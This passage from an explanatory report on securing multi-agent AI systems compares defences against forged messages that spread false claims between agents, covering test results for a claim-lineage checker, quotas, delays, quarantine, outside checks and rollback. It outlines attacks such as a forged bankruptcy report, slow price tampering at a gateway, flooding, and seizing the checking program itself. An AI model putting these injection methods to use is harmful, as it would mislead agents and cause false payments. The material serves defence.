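| LangGraph, security fix | 99.4% | 23.3% | 23.3% | 23.3% |

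These reductions are large, but the defence was much weaker in LangGraph, where checking every uncertain claim did not help against the security message.

Xie and colleagues compared their program with three other defences. In self-review, each agent checked its own output before sending it. AGrail, an existing guard, accepted or rejected whole messages, and a control-flow guard checked whether one agent was allowed to hand work to another. The next table also includes runs in which the attacker stated the claim plainly. These attacks seldom worked, even without a defence.

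| Defence | Final product free of the false claim | Final product also usable | Tokens per usable product | Time per usable product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 s |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 s |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 s |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 s |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 s |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 s |

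Self-review kept the two disguised claims out in only about 6% of runs. AGrail kept false claims out more often, but it replaced each rejected message with a placeholder, and the agents then seldom finished the job. Removing a single claim disrupted the work far less than removing a whole message. Strict mode seems less worthwhile than Balanced, since it used almost twice as many tokens for a gain of one or two points.

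The checks did little unless the program also acted on the results. When the researchers kept the checks but turned off blocking and correction, only 3.1% of the final products were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no defence. That version still used 34,991 tokens. With blocking but without splitting messages into claims, 40.0% of the final products were free of the false claim, though the results varied widely between runs.

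In the fitted model, Speed mode lowered β from 0.42 to 0.07 in LangGraph and from 0.26 to 0.05 in AutoGen. The share of agents holding the claim at the end fell from 80% to 18% in LangGraph and from 76% to 17% in AutoGen. But the model still predicts that the claim will spread at these values, because the fitted recovery rate was zero in both frameworks. The defence apparently slowed the claim enough for the agents to finish before it had spread far, so a longer project might give different results.

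Speed mode never looks anything up, so it blocks a claim only if the claim contradicts something already confirmed. Its success suggests that many of the planted claims contradicted confirmed ones, or that agents relied less on claims marked uncertain. If the bankruptcy report contradicted nothing in the record, the program would forward it as uncertain. Even Strict mode could confirm or reject the report only if the knowledge base contained this morning's news.

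Xie and colleagues tested only a single planted message, and did not test an attacker who adapted to the defence. A program that can read, change or drop any message is also an attractive target. An attacker who controlled it would have more power than an attacker at the gateway, because other agents would treat its confirmations as facts.

Lineage is less useful for detecting slow degradation. Each false price arrives in a new report and doesn't contradict yesterday's price, since prices can change overnight. The lineage record would help once someone discovered the error, because it would show which forecasts and orders relied on the false prices.

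### Fewer links between agents

Lineage lowers the chance that an agent accepts a false claim, while removing links lowers the number of agents that receive it. In the earlier branching calculation, each holder of a claim wrote to 3 agents, and each of them accepted it with probability 0.6, which gave 1.8 new holders. Suppose the company removes half the links, so that each holder writes to 1.5 agents on average. The number of new holders is then

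1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

Each step now adds fewer holders than the one before, so the cascade dies out. After four steps, the expected total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴, or about 4 agents, down from 22. With no limit on the number of steps, the expected total is still only 10. But 10 agents may be the whole system, and a single agent may be enough to cause harm if it can release money.

By the same calculation, a genuine warning that a component is dangerous, or a correction to a false report, would also reach about 4 agents instead of 22. Agents with fewer links have fewer messages to compare and fewer other agents that might notice a mistake. The scheduling agent may learn about a delayed delivery too late to reschedule the assembly.

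The company therefore shouldn't choose links at random. OWASP recommends limiting communication by role, which would let the scheduling agent tell the finance agent about delivery dates but not about a supplier's solvency. Corrections could travel over a separate channel that reaches every agent, but only a few people or programs should be able to write to it, because an attacker with write access could start a cascade with a single message.

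The experiments described earlier only partly support the idea that fewer links between agents are safer, because which links carry an attacker's messages matters more than how many links there are.

### Quotas and delays

A quota limits how many messages an agent can send or how much work it can request. If the planning agent can read 360 messages an hour and has six senders, each could have a quota of 60 an hour. An attacker who controls one sender can then use at most a sixth of the planning agent's time, and the queue doesn't keep growing. The quota must apply to an authenticated identity, or the attacker could get around it by sending under many names.

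*MAGIQ* (2026) describes a way to use cryptography to limit the total number of requests agents can make for a task. The user can set this limit before the agents start work. The agents receive tokens from hash chains of fixed length, so 4 chains of 15 tokens allow at most 60 requests.

Quotas restrict honest agents most when something unusual happens. A strike at a port might give the market agent 200 urgent changes to report in an hour, but it could send only 60. The company could allow a reserve for emergencies, but an attacker would try to use that too. Quotas do almost nothing against the price attack, which needs only one message a day, or against a cascade that starts with one forged report.

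Delays can limit the harm from both. The company could let agents plan and draft orders immediately but hold payments and cancellations for a day. If someone has a 10% chance each hour of noticing a false report, they would notice 57% of such reports within 8 hours and 92% within 24 hours. The forged bankruptcy report might be exposed the next morning, when the real market agent reports that the supplier is trading normally.

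The attacker could respond by blocking that report, so a payment should go ahead only after fresh confirmation, not because nobody objected. If the news is true, waiting for confirmation delays the purchase, and other buyers may take the remaining stock. Against slow degradation, a delay helps only if somebody uses it to check the price.

### Quarantine

Quarantine isolates a message, link or agent while someone investigates. A sequential test or graph detector might trigger it. OWASP also advises watching for a blocked agent that tries to rejoin under another name.

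If most alarms are false, as in the earlier scanner example, a company that cut off an agent at every alarm would repeatedly stop its own work. Holding only the suspicious message disrupts less work, and the sender can usually confirm or resend it within minutes.

An attacker on the link could make altered messages look suspicious so that the company isolates the honest agent named as their sender. Before isolating an agent, the company should therefore compare the logs from both ends of the link. If the logs differ, it should quarantine the link and use another route.

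### Checking against an outside source

A source that doesn't depend on the agents' messages can reveal and correct an error. In the averaging model, such a source also limited how large the error could become. For the purchasing system, ordinary software could fetch the supplier's catalogue directly and compare the listed price with the planning agent's. The request shouldn't pass through the same gateway as the market agent's reports, because an attacker there could change both.

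The more often the company checks the price, the less a slow attacker can distort it. If the attacker raises the price by 2% a day and the company corrects it every seven days, the error reaches at most about 15%. With daily checks, it can't exceed 2%. Checking one price daily takes little effort, but a company with thousands of components may have to limit daily checks to the most expensive ones.

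Some claims are hard to check against an outside source. A supplier's financial problems, for example, may not become public for weeks, and its own website is unlikely to report them first. The outside source may also be wrong, in which case the company has only moved the weak point from the gateway to the catalogue.

### Restoring an earlier state

Correcting the price doesn't remove the notes and forecasts that agents based on it. OWASP's Playbook 2 recommends keeping snapshots of agents' memory so that a company can roll back to a known good state. Rolling back is fairly simple after a rapid cascade, because the forged report arrived at a specific time and the snapshot from an hour earlier doesn't contain it.

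A slow attack has no obvious starting point. Suppose the company discovers on day 40 that its price is far too high, and it has a snapshot from each day. It can check the middle snapshot against old catalogue prices, then repeat the check in the earlier half if the error is already there, or in the later half if it isn't. This finds the first wrong price in at most six comparisons, as long as the prices stayed wrong from then on. But if legitimate prices often differ from the catalogue by 2%, the first few days of the attack will look normal. To be safe, the company has to restore an earlier snapshot, and it loses more legitimate work.

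If the company keeps snapshots for only 30 days, every snapshot may contain false prices. Signed reports would help, because the company could compare the market agent's copies with the planning agent's to see what the market agent really sent and when the planning agent's copies began to differ. With a lineage record, the company could also delete only the conclusions that relied on a false price and keep the agents' notes on delivery times.

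The company should secure the link before it restores anything, or the attacker can start again the next day. It also needs to keep the list of accepted message numbers outside the snapshot. Otherwise a planning agent restored to day 10 would have no record of reports 11 to 40, and would accept them again if the attacker resent them.

Rollback leaves orders and payments in place, so someone still has to contact the suppliers and cancel what they can.

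### Comparison of measures

In the table, "tested" marks an effect that researchers measured in an experiment, and "reasoned" marks one that follows from how the measure works or from the calculations above.

| Measure | Slow degradation | Rapid cascade | Flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed messages | Expose each altered report, but not false content that the sender signs (reasoned) | Stop altered messages, but also stop the work (tested by Chen and colleagues) | Make it easy to discard messages from unknown senders (reasoned) |
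| Evidence from a separate log | Little help with prices (reasoned) | Stops most false claims of a few kinds before agents repeat them (tested by Ghosh) | No protection against volume (reasoned) |
| Claim lineage with blocking | Weak at detection, useful for repair (reasoned) | Large reduction, less reliable in LangGraph (tested by Xie and colleagues) | Repeated claims count as one source, but checking them adds work (reasoned) |
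| Fewer links | Fewer agents receive the false value (reasoned) | Depends on which links remain (tested, mixed results) | Fewer agents can send to the target (reasoned) |
| Quotas | Almost no effect (reasoned) | Little effect, since one message may be enough (reasoned) | Limit the volume from each sender (reasoned) |
| Delay before irreversible actions | Helps only if someone checks the value (reasoned) | Gives a correction time to arrive (reasoned) | Gives time to clear the queue, but costs deadlines (reasoned) |
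| Quarantine | Works only after detection (reasoned) | Blocking false claims was essential to the lineage defence (tested by Xie and colleagues) | Stops a known sender (reasoned) |
| Outside source | Limits the error and corrects it (reasoned) | Exposes claims that the source covers (reasoned) | No protection against volume (reasoned) |
| Rollback | Difficult if the start is unknown (reasoned) | Removes the claim from memory, but not its effects outside the system (reasoned) | Removes stored copies (reasoned) |
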